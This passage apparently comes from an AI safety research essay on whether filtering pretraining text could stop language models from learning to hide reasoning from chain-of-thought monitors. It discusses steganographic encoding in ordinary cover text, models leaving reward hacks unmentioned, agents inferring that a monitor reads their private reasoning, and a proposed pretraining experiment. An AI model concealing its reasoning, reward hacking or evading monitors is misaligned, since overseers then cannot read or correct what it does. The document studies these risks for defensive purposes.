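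A model can't discover the result of a laboratory experiment by practising. RL could teach it the answers to biology questions, but only if whoever scores its attempts already has those answers. RL can teach a model to hide its reasoning without anyone knowing how to do it, because a monitor can score each attempt. Skaf and colleagues' coin model found "R" and "L" this way.

Filtering is most useful against a skill that RL can't find without examples. Omission isn't such a skill, since models already leave some of their hacks unmentioned before any training against a monitor. Filtering out examples of omission would also remove a large part of human writing, including most novels. RL can also find simple codes without examples, though less reliably.

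Steganographic reasoning is a better candidate for filtering, because RL failed to teach it on ordinary cover texts even when the prompt supplied a scheme. But the corpus has hardly any demonstrations to remove, so filtering could only keep them scarce. That would matter if demonstrations became more common, and research on the subject may be making them so. Schulz and colleagues released the code, configurations and results of all their experiments, including the programs that insert hidden computations into ordinary answers. Anyone who publishes the output of those programs adds to the number of demonstrations available.

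A filter would also have to recognise the demonstrations. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found it difficult to recognise even text about weapons. Their most accurate classifier on generated test documents was a large model with written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the combined filter slightly raised the model's score on the test of harmful knowledge. Successful steganographic reasoning would be far harder to spot, since it looks like ordinary text, such as a holiday list. A filter that could reliably find such passages would also make a good monitor, so developers would have much less to worry about.

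Most demonstrations would probably appear in papers and datasets that explain what they contain, so they would be easy to find. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest filtering out research that describes effective strategies for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. This might catch most of the useful examples, but some would get through, and a model might still learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

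Filtered models might also be easier to retrain on concealment than on biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good data would slow anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge, and note that the test set and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A program can write demonstrations of concealment for almost nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Omission seems to be a propensity, while a specific encoding scheme is more like precise knowledge. The general ability to compute inside a cover text is neither, and it may depend more on how much a model can do in one forward pass than on its training text.

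### Objections to removing text about monitoring

Haskins and colleagues suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining corpora. This would affect a model's motive for hiding its reasoning rather than its skill at hiding it. One objection is that a capable model could still guess that something reads its chain of thought, because it may know that developers test AI systems, that written reasoning is easy to read, and that other programs are inspected for faults.

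AI agents can also learn from experience that they are being monitored. *Noticing the Watcher* found that agents could infer that a monitor was reading their supposedly private reasoning when it blocked some of their actions. A developer who filters the corpus may therefore still reveal the monitor if it visibly intervenes.

There is some evidence that models can recognise a gap in their knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their filtered models. These classifiers could tell medical text from other text almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as models grew. But recognising that a subject is unfamiliar is much easier than reconstructing it. The filtered models still gave nonsensical answers to medical questions, such as describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

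I think the objection is stronger for the existence of monitors than for their details. A model might easily guess that a monitor exists, but it would have more trouble guessing which model does the monitoring, what its instructions are, or which kinds of reasoning it tends to miss. Filtering out those details could be worthwhile even if we can't keep a capable model from learning that monitors exist.

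Another objection is that models ignorant of AI risk would make worse research assistants. AI safety researchers increasingly hope to use models in their work, and a model that has never read about reward hacking or monitoring would be little help in designing a monitor. It would also give policymakers and the public poor advice about these risks. Most papers that explain how models evade monitors also explain how to prevent it.

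Developers who filter papers about monitors out of the training text could partly make up for the loss by supplying those papers in the prompt when a model assists with safety research. Models in ordinary deployment would go without them. EleutherAI proposes something similar for biology, with databases of sensitive knowledge that only trusted users' models can consult. The assistant would know about monitors during the research, but those sessions would be easier to watch closely than everything else the model does. Supplied papers are a poor replacement for broad background knowledge, though. Filtered models used information in the prompt nearly as well as unfiltered ones in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but it only required them to find an answer in a short passage.

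Filtering out text on a subject may also have side effects on a model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour after safety training, perhaps because they had learned less about it. Similarly, a model that has never read about reward hacking might start doing it during RL without having learned that its developers would object.

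### The missing pretraining experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the scarcity hypothesis directly by varying the number of concealment demonstrations in pretraining text. In the closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what models read about AI systems. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on an ordinary corpus, one on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed, and two on the ordinary corpus plus generated documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

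The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. Some questions came from articles on AI safety, and the generated documents covered similar scenarios. Others came from textbooks, and no generated documents matched them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
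|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of aligned AI helped more than removing discussion of AI, so a developer worried about models' motives might do better to add text than to filter it. Some differences remained after later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

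The experiment measured what the models were inclined to choose, not what they could do, since choosing option B takes no skill at concealment. The results are good evidence that about 1% of a corpus can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show whether the same amount of text could teach a difficult computation.

Researchers could easily adapt this design by pretraining otherwise identical models on corpora with no demonstrations of concealment, a few, or many, then counting how many training steps each model needs to learn steganographic reasoning. That number should fall steeply as demonstrations increase if scarcity is the limit, and much less if the limit is how much a model can do in one forward pass. Adding articles about monitors to half of the corpora would show whether facts about monitors and examples of concealment reinforce each other.

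The amounts of text and computing are feasible. At 1,000 tokens each, the 163,000 demonstrations that taught Schulz and colleagues' Qwen model would total about 163 million tokens. One per cent of a 500-billion-token corpus is 5 billion tokens, about 30 times as much. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for each model. They found that changing only the last tenth of the training text produced most of the benefit of their good examples. Starting from an existing model could therefore save computing, though a new skill might take longer to learn than an inclination.

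A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to reason steganographically whatever text it is trained on. Researchers could make the task easier by using simple secret tasks and cover texts full of arbitrary choices, such as the knapsack puzzle. Training on more of the relevant text could also make a model hide its reasoning less. In Tice and colleagues' study, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one after later training, possibly because early exposure made the behaviour easier to suppress.

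The experiment would also produce billions of tokens of correct, varied examples of hidden reasoning, which is exactly the text the researchers might want to keep out of other models' training data. They could publish the results and withhold the corpus, but that would make the work harder for others to check.
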